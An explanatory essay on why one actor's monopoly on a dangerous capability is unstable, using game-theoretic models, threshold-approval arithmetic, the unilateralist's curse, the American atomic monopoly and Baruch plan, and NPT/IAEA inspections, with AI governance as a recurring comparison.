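# Why one actor's monopoly on a dangerous capability is unstable, and how nuclear, financial and internet regimes share control

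## What it means for a dangerous capability to have one holder or several

A monopoly on a dangerous capability exists when one state, company or group alone holds something that could endanger whole societies, and alone decides how to use it. The United States had such a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949. A recurring claim in arms control, and now in AI policy, is that no one should have this sole control, and that several independent parties should have to agree before anyone uses or changes such a capability, or should at least be able to check what its holder does. Constitutions rest on the same idea. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for governing AI along constitutional lines, cites separation of powers and federalism as designs that divide authority to prevent tyranny.

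The case against having several holders deserves as much weight. Each extra holder is another party to race against, another place from which secrets can leak and another organisation that can have an accident. On AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and institutional constraints. That is true but too general, because people use the word "shared" both for arrangements that raise the risk and for arrangements that lower it.

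### Three meanings of "unstable"

Calling a monopoly unstable may simply mean that it will not last, because rivals will copy, rediscover or steal the capability. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum essay about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that other leading AI laboratories will not stay far behind, and that comparable offensive capabilities will reach competitors and eventually open models, which anyone can download. Whether the end of a monopoly leads to disaster depends on who has the capability afterwards and what rules they follow.

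Or the speaker may mean that the monopoly is dangerous while it lasts, because others react to it. They spy, race to catch up, or take preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop a rival before it gains a decisive lead. The harm comes from these reactions and can come early, even if the lead would have disappeared on its own a few years later.

A monopoly can also be dangerous because it is too stable. If nobody can challenge it, nothing checks its holder, so "unstable" describes this case poorly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that concentrated power over AI infrastructure will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established", and describes a loop in which more data improves models, better models attract more users, and those users generate more data. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the extreme case of a few people controlling an AI powerful enough to dominate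 humanity, and concludes that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

The forecasts of rapid spread and permanent concentration can both hold only if they concern different things. To some extent they do, because the forum essay is about what models can do, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* is about the data centres and cloud companies behind them. A rival may be able to match last year's model long before it can build comparable data centres.

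Each meaning calls for a different remedy. If the lead will fade, the urgent task is to agree on rules for later holders. If rivals may strike, the leader has to reassure them, probably by letting them inspect the capability or take part in decisions about it. If nobody will ever catch up, outsiders need to build constraints before the lead is complete, because afterwards the holder has no reason to accept any. These remedies can conflict. Helping a second party catch up prevents permanent dominance, but it creates a second place where theft or misuse can happen.

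### Four mechanisms

A monopoly on a dangerous capability is unstable largely because rivals have reasons to acquire the capability too. Profit draws in competitors, so the only ice-cream seller on a crowded beach soon faces a second. With a dangerous capability, fear also drives rivals, because a state without the weapon depends on the restraint of the state that has it.

Misuse or capture can also come from within. For example, a bookkeeper who alone signs the cheques can empty the account. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has edited a book on insider threats, told Stanford News (2017) that these threats are ubiquitous in military services, intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories. Any given employee is very unlikely to betray the institution, but the damage can be enormous. Capture is the same problem on a larger scale, where a faction or a new owner takes over the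 whole institution and everything it controls.

A single point of failure can cause harm without anyone intending it, as when a household loses its only front-door key. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure in these services could hit many firms at once. This suggests that the danger begins well before the number of suppliers falls to one.

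A less obvious problem is that the holder cannot make its promises credible. A child who cuts the cake and also takes the first slice can promise fair shares, but nothing makes her keep the promise. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions two states can find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He gave two explanations for why they fight anyway, one of which is that they may be unable to commit credibly to the settlement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that this inability leads to preventive war when power shifts greatly and quickly.

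In Powell's basic model, two states divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, one side wins everything with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the other. These amounts add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole prize, so some peaceful split always leaves both sides better off than war.

A shift in power can cause a war even when both sides would do better by sharing. In an invented example, a leader and a rival dispute a prize that yields 1 unit a year for ten years, and war would destroy 20% of it. The rival has an even chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, when the leader's new weapon will be ready. Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units to the rival. If it waits, the leader might hand over the entire first year's yield, but from the second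 year the leader needs to offer only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 units a year to make fighting pointless. The rival would then end up with 1 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.72 units. An even split for all ten years would give each side 5 units, more than the 4 that each expects from war, but the rival knows the leader will have every reason to break that deal in year two. So the rival attacks, even though neither side bears the other malice or misunderstands the situation.

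The result depends on the shift being big and fast, and on whether an attack could succeed. If the same change took decades, the parties could adjust their terms as they went. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Whether readers agree will depend largely on how quickly they expect a lead in AI to become a lead in military power.

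### What "several actors" can mean

Suppose five neighbours keep a dangerous tool in a shed. If each has a key that opens the door, they have separate possession, meaning that each actor holds the capability and can use it without the others. Under joint control, the door has several locks and each neighbour has the key to only one. No one can then use or change the capability unless several independent parties agree. A common form is a threshold rule, which requires any *k* of *n* parties to agree before an action goes ahead, such as any three of five.

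Other arrangements do not change who holds the capability. Outside verification lets parties without the capability check what its holder does, as an auditor checks a company's books. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes a strong version for AI, in which independent oversight bodies could subpoena evidence and impose sanctions. Common standards are rules that separate holders agree to follow, with each holder's own authorities enforcing them, much as countries agree on what road signs mean but leave the fines to their own police. Multi-party governance is any arrangement that uses one or more of joint control, outside verification and common standards.

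Actors who each hold a dangerous capability separately do not share control of it. Separate possession solves some of the problems of monopoly, since no single holder dominates and the loss of one does not disable the rest. But it also increases the number of people who could do the damage alone, while under joint control several people would have to go wrong together.

### The arithmetic of acting alone and acting together

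Suppose each of five parties has a 5% chance of misusing the capability over some period, and the parties are independent, so misuse by one doesn't make misuse by another more likely. If only one party holds the capability, the risk of misuse is 5%. If all five hold it separately, the risk that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. With twenty holders, it would be about 64%.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, at least three parties have to go wrong together. There are ten possible groups of three, five of four and one of five, so the probability is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. This risk is nearly two hundred times lower than if the same five parties each held the capability separately.

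That figure depends heavily on the five being compromised independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a shared weakness, such as the same faulty software or a company that employs all of their security staff, compromises all five at once. The risk under the 3-of-5 rule rises to about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the shared weakness, so requiring a fourth or fifth approval would barely reduce it.

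Requiring consent from several parties can also block necessary actions, such as repairing a fault or responding to an attack. If each of five parties independently refuses a needed action 10% of the time, a rule requiring unanimity would block the action about 41% of the time, while a rule requiring any three to agree would block it about 0.9% of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of 5 | Misuse, parties independent | Misuse, with a 2% shared weakness | Needed action blocked |
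|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate possession) | 22.6% | 24.2% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 41% |

On these numbers, the options in the middle of the table are best, and spending money to make the parties truly different from one another does more good than adding a fourth signature.

A dispute about guards at nuclear sites shows how much such calculations depend on their assumptions. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards, but Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding them could backfire for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, where a single fault defeats the main system and its backups together. The second is social shirking, where each guard leaves the work to colleagues, and the third is overcompensation, where people who feel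 protected take more risks. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested all three and supported two. Shirking is an obvious worry for threshold rules too, because a party may approve a request without scrutinizing it if two others have already approved it.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, granted that a larger force is more likely to include a traitor. But a larger force also has enough people for a two-man rule, under which nobody is ever alone at a point where one insider could cause a catastrophe. (Russia's nuclear weapons guards, he notes, use a three-man rule.) He also tested Sagan's model of shirking, in which each extra guard subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness and a force of six is worthless. When Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, effectiveness no longer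 collapsed. No public data showed which curve was right. The 5%, 10% and 2% above also lack supporting data. They illustrate the trade-off and should not be read as estimates for any real government or company.

### When the most optimistic holder decides

*Misalignment or misuse?* argues against giving several people separate access to an AI that could dominate humanity, because any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that separate possession is a problem even when every holder has good intentions, because if each can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. They imagine twenty nations that all want what is best for the world, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen conclude that the scheme would do more harm than good,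 but one concludes the opposite and releases the particles, which cools the planet.

In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*\*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* agents estimates that value with their own random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *V*\* is negative and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for misuse under separate possession. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, one agent errs about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and about 58% with five.

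Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. One magazine's decision was enough to end the secrecy, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the publication did net harm.

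The curse is a strong argument against separate possession and favours joint control. One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is a majority vote among those able to act, which cuts the chance of a mistaken launch in the five-agent example from 58% to about 3%. They also point out the opposite problem. Where any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic one decides, as when a single permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. This is the problem with unanimity given in the last row of the table.

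The curse is worse when agents behave naively. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through the case of scientists who could each publish a risky paper. A rational scientist notices that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others have probably seen reasons for caution. Suppose there are fifteen scientists whose private judgements are each right 75% of the time. If they all follow their own judgement, a harmful paper gets published about 99% of the time. In the rational equilibrium, even a scientist whose own judgement favours publishing does so only about 15% of the time, which lowers the risk to about 43% by the post's formulas. A majority vote lowers it to about 2%.

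History provides a more difficult objection to discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that society already punishes dissent in many ways, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. The essay accepts that weapons technology requires particular caution, but holds that people in that field already understand the harms and that well-meaning loners are at most a minor factor. The *Progressive* case counts against that last claim.

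In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) sensibly argues that markets, drug trials and treaty negotiations already catch most individual errors, and that a society that relies on bold inventors should not want them all to wait for a majority. The curse matters where such checks are missing, which he says is the case for small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He expected future AI to fit all three descriptions.

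But a vote binds only those who accept it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each carry out the same geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority decision. The fifth also wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A 3-of-5 rule offers no protection against that nation, and the other four are back to separate possession unless they can stop it.

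## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949, and the plan to end it

The United States government publicly accepted that its atomic monopoly would not last. A few people wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb too. In 1946 the government instead offered to hand the most dangerous parts of nuclear work to an international body. The government carried out neither proposal, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

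### How the monopoly ended

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, tested its first device in July 1945. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American war science, had warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test.

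The forecast was nearly exact, yet the Soviet test surprised most American intelligence and military planners, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written to draw lessons for AI. Even Bush and Conant seem to have grown more confident that the monopoly would last. In March 1946 both signed the covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), saying they seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could build atomic weapons within five years.

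Spying helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, though nobody can say exactly how much time it saved. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. He gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The Soviet Union still needed years of industrial work to make the plutonium, and much of the science was never secret. Physicists around the world knew by the start of the war that a bomb was possible in theory. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, notes that the American government itself published an account of the basic science, the Smyth report, in August 1945.

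By bombing Hiroshima, the United States showed the Soviet Union that an atomic bomb worked. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the Soviet project sped up as a result.

American secrecy also failed to stop an ally, Britain, from building a bomb. Britain had started the first serious bomb programme, then moved its experts into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act, cut off the exchange of nuclear secrets with foreign countries and made no exception for Britain. The British, who had restarted their own project after Hiroshima, continued without American help and tested a bomb in October 1952. They might have wanted their own bomb anyway, for prestige, but the Act ruled out sharing American work, which would have been the cheapest alternative.

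### What the lead was worth

James Byrnes, President Truman's secretary of state, began as a hawk on the bomb, but by December 1945 he had adopted a plan for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the change to his discovery that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

Wu similarly concludes that, over the whole period, the United States tried to use the bomb in place of a large army, but the weapon was too destructive to be useful for influencing the shifts of power after the war. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary became Communist people's republics while only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948.

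The bomb may still have deterred a Soviet advance into western Europe. American forces had gone home quickly after the war, and a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, records Washington's belief that Soviet troops threatened Europe. Deterring them would have been a major benefit, but nobody can show that they would have moved west without the bomb. The record indicates that the monopoly did not let Washington dictate terms in eastern Europe or in the talks about the bomb itself.

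The American arsenal was also small for most of the monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. By 1959, with two superpowers building atomic and hydrogen bombs, the number was above 10,000.

### The case for attacking first

Powell's account of preventive war fits the United States after 1945, because its relative power was about to decline. In late 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the remedy might be for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with immediate war unless it gave up nuclear weapons. (Some proposals for deterring rival AI projects now rest on a comparable threat.) In August 1950, after the Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, argued in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech.

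An American attack on the Soviet Union would probably have failed. With fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, the United States could have destroyed some Soviet cities, but it had few ground forces left to stop a Soviet advance across Europe. Truman's advisers rejected preventive war for similar reasons in a secret 1950 strategy review, judging that bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender.

Americans also disliked the idea of starting a war. Barnard and colleagues thought that this reluctance, together with the country's political institutions, would put the United States at a disadvantage once other countries had the bomb and surprise attack became possible. Waiting for a bigger arsenal also gave the Soviet Union time to build a bomb. It had tested one by the end of 1949, when the American stockpile had passed 100 bombs.

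### An international owner for the dangerous work

The Acheson–Lilienthal report set out the most detailed alternative to keeping the monopoly. A board of five men worked on it for more than seven weeks under a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency, chaired the board. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

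The board first tried to design an inspection system but gave up, because most of the steps toward nuclear power are nearly the same as the steps toward a bomb. A country pursuing either one mines uranium, then makes plutonium in a reactor or separates out uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. An inspector at a lawful plant would therefore have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product.

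By one estimate, a single plant that separated uranium-235 by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments. The board doubted that good engineers would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fail to recognise a factory that used a method they had never heard of. Worst of all, a government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

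So the board changed what would count as a violation. If an international body owned all the dangerous activities, nobody else could lawfully carry them on, and an unauthorised mine would be a warning whatever its owner claimed to want the uranium for. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making the weapon. Their scheme for an Atomic Development Authority had four parts:

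1. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, a metal that can also yield bomb material. It would search for new deposits and do all the mining.
2. It would own and run the large reactors and separation plants. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no cheat knew more than it did.
3. It would lease "denatured" fuel, which contained an added substance meant to make it unfit for bombs. Countries and companies could use this fuel under licence to do research, make radioactive materials for medicine and eventually generate power.
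4. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that none had a threatening share.

The plan depended on luck in physics and geology. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and the board understood that rich deposits occurred only in special conditions. If people could have made bombs from common materials such as clay or iron, nobody could have watched all the sources.

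Spreading the plants among countries was a safeguard in case the whole scheme collapsed. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, and the board thought any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. But if a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would notice and could take over similar plants on theirs. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of such a seizure, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. If secret preparation saved that country four months and the other powers took two months to respond, its lead would be about six months, compared with the four years the United States had.

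That insurance was also dangerous, because if the Authority broke down, several countries would be about a year from a bomb of their own, possibly including some that had no nuclear industry before the Authority arrived. The board also left open which decisions would need the consent of individual governments and which the Authority could make alone. The answer would determine whether the scheme amounted to joint control.

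Denaturing was also a weak point. The board admitted that a skilled country could remove the added substance, and guessed that material taken from one power reactor might yield a few bombs after two or three years. After questions from the public, General Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, called a group of its scientists together to study denaturing, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible. That is true of plutonium, but diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium makes it unusable in a bomb until someone separates it again. For both materials, the line between safe and dangerous work was less secure than the plan required.

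### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed it. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have wanted to avoid looking like a messenger for other people's work, to protect the United States if the Soviet Union broke the agreement, and to leave private companies a larger role, including in mining and refining.

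Baruch's main addition was punishment. Enforcement in the original scheme relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate penalties, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said no country should be able to veto it. Under the United Nations Charter, sanctions needed the agreement of all five great powers: the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China.

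The clause removing the veto addressed a real problem, because a great power that cheated could otherwise block its own punishment. But without the veto, the Soviet Union could expect to lose almost any vote, because the United States had many more friends in the body. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the clause as "unrealistic".

Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, and they are surely right. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was the threat of war. Other countries could make that threat without a vote, and a vote would not have made the war less dreadful. Baruch spent much of his effort on a clause that offended Moscow and gave Washington little extra protection.

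The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its full knowledge, but only after an adequate control system was working. One of the first steps would be a survey of uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington would give up little in the early stages and could quit the plan while keeping what it had learned.

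Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing the reverse order. His treaty would ban atomic weapons first and require their owners to destroy them within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. One new committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance.

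Each government wanted the other to accept the greater risk first. Baruch's proposal would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium while American bombs still existed, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that no one was secretly building others. Neither government could make a believable promise about what it would do afterwards.

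Smaller, overlapping steps might have helped. A State Department plan of December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But it was hard to match one country's concessions with another's, because a country that gave up its bombs could build more if it kept its plants and engineers, while a country that disclosed the locations of its uranium mines could not make them secret again.

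At the end of December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for Baruch's proposal. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. OSTI judges that the plan had failed by early 1947, although the negotiators kept meeting. They admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and suspended the talks in November 1949, after the Soviet test.

### Why the plan failed

The unfair sequence predated Baruch's plan, although many accounts blame him for it. Barnard and colleagues had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and they assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any point. Acheson's committee stressed that nothing in the design required the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Without Baruch's sanctions, the offer would have been less insulting, but the Soviet Union would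 still have had to trust an armed rival for years.

The evidence is stronger that the Soviet Union was determined to have a bomb. It sped up its programme after Hiroshima, ten months before Baruch spoke, and continued it throughout the talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's treaty, and proposed it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

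Documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. This does not prove that they would have refused all terms, since they may have doubted a deal because of the offers they had seen. Still, every version of the American plan required foreigners to survey Soviet territory and run plants there, which was a lot to ask of Stalin.

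The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought secrecy was the danger. In 1944, before the bomb existed, he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on control. They did not take his advice. An early approach might have reduced the suspicion that followed, and it is the most interesting of the missed chances because it came before either side had much to give up.

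By 1946, secrecy was a smaller obstacle. Most of what the commission's members needed to know was already public or on lists that a committee of Manhattan Project scientists had recommended releasing sooner or later. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a rival's five-year programme by a year at most. Moscow already had Fuchs's material, so it probably stood to gain even less. By then, secrecy mostly damaged trust. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February and March 1946, just as the board was finishing its work.

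American domestic politics seems to explain the tone of the offer better than its failure. Russell, who had welcomed the plan at first, later complained that Congress had insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would not accept. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian who believes that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. They find that the administration had given up hope of international control by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. A more committed president could have sent a better envoy, but it is hard to imagine one who would have destroyed the American bombs first while Soviet troops were in the middle of Europe.

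Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. This is convincing for the second half of 1946, because neither government was still negotiating in the hope of agreement. It is less convincing for 1944, when the two countries were allies and nobody had yet made a serious offer.

One episode cannot settle whether international control is possible. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, and advise readers to learn more from how the participants formed beliefs and made decisions than from the result. Their evidence comes mainly from the American side, because historians have written less about Soviet policy. This may make mistakes in Washington look more important than they were.

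The circumstances were also unusual. A catastrophic war had just ended, the world had seen what the bomb did to two cities, and prominent scientists were campaigning for control. Zaidi and Dafoe use such conditions to explain how such a radical plan became official policy. People who want to share control of another technology may not have similar conditions to help them.

After 1949, countries acquired the bomb one at a time, and each controlled its own. France followed Britain in 1960, and China followed in 1964. Governments later agreed on a treaty to slow the spread, but they left reactors and enrichment plants under national control and sent inspectors to check them, an arrangement Lilienthal's board had considered and rejected.

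## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main agreement that limits how many states have the bomb. It opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. They run their own nuclear plants, and most let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material goes into weapons. The IAEA began work in Vienna in 1957. Proposals for a world AI agency often use it as a model.

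### The bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help other states make them. All other parties promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA checks on all their peaceful nuclear material.

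In return, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV, and those with the technology promise to share it as fully as possible. Under Article VI, all parties, including the five, promise to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article has no deadline and no procedure for deciding whether a state has done enough.

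The treaty limits the number of states with nuclear weapons and provides outside verification that the other members keep their promise not to acquire them. It does not put existing weapons under joint control, so an American or Chinese leader can use them without foreign consent. Taken literally, Article I would even prevent joint control, because it bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring control of their weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which presumably includes an international body.

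The treaty's ban on transferring control of nuclear weapons followed a dispute about sharing them. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, which it saw as a way to share control within the alliance. The Soviet Union refused to agree to a treaty while such schemes remained possible, because it thought they would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The United States eventually dropped the proposal.

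Any party can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Together with Article IV, this lets a state build an enrichment plant under inspection, learn to run it, and then withdraw with the plant and the skills. The other parties get advance notice, but the treaty gives them no right to take anything back.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

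Most states without nuclear weapons sign an agreement modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The agreement's technical aim is to detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use.

The state first gives the IAEA a declaration that lists its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA asks for preliminary information on a new plant as soon as a government decides to build it.

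The next step is accounting for the nuclear material. Each site consists of one or more "material balance areas", and the operator keeps separate books for each. Staff record all nuclear material that enters or leaves an area and periodically count what is physically there. The state must send the IAEA the resulting balance within 30 days of the count.

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. During a visit they compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also look for tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another plant for the inspection. Some operators report daily movements of material to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors then arrive at random times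 on short notice, when the operator can't easily adjust the figures it has already sent.

The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state every year. An unexplained shortage of nuclear material or a refusal to let inspectors in can count as an anomaly. The IAEA can therefore report that it cannot rule out diversion, even if it has not caught the state making a bomb.

If inspectors find non-compliance, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* treats the Board's formal finding as a separate step, so governments rather than inspectors decide whether a state has broken its agreement. Fisher (2023) explains that the Board must then call on the state to correct the violation and report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also suspend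 IAEA assistance to the state. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country or authorise the use of force. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can each veto these measures, so the veto problem that Baruch tried to solve in 1946 remains.

### How much material, and how fast

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235. A bomb can be made with less. The one dropped on Nagasaki contained a little over 6 kg of plutonium.

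The time inspectors have to notice missing material depends on how long a state would take to turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The detection goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary and apply to states where the IAEA has not ruled out hidden nuclear work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
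| Highly enriched uranium in compounds such as oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the inspectors' detection goal is longer than the time a prepared state would need to turn them into bomb components. The estimates leave out transport and final assembly, which gives inspectors a little more time, and they assume that the state has already built its secret workshops and tested the other parts of the bomb. A monthly check would probably deter a state that fears exposure, but it cannot guarantee that other governments would have enough time to act.

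### A missing-material calculation

The IAEA calls the gap in a plant's books "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The formula is:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 50 kg. It adds 800 kg, ships out 790 kg and finds 54 kg at the final count. According to its records, it should have 50 + 800 − 790 = 60 kg, so 6 kg are missing.

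A gap of 6 kg is well within the normal range and does not show that anyone stole plutonium. Plutonium sticks to pipes, and no instrument measures a tank of solution perfectly. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when a plant of this type balances its plutonium accounts, which is 8 kg on a throughput of 800 kg.

The expected error is also as large as a significant quantity, 8 kg. If errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors who want to keep the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the IAEA's usual ceiling, should raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645 × 8 = 13.2 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then have about a 26% chance of triggering the alarm. For that chance to reach 90%, the theft would have to be about 23 kg, nearly three bombs' worth.

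With the same 1% error, a plant that handled 80 kg a year would have an expected error of only 0.8 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would be obvious. Accounting alone therefore works well for small plants and for reactors, where inspectors can count solid fuel assemblies. At large plants that handle powders and liquids, inspectors also need cameras, seals and frequent visits.

### What Iraq and North Korea revealed

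Even perfect nuclear accounts cover only what a state has declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a secret weapons programme. It included electromagnetic separation, a way of enriching uranium that the Manhattan Project had used. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors knew well, but in buildings they had not been visiting. Lilienthal's board had feared that inspectors would miss this kind of activity.

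Iraq had also planned to use the material that inspectors did know about. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a rushed effort to turn highly enriched fuel from its research reactors into a bomb before anyone could react, but the Gulf War stopped the effort.

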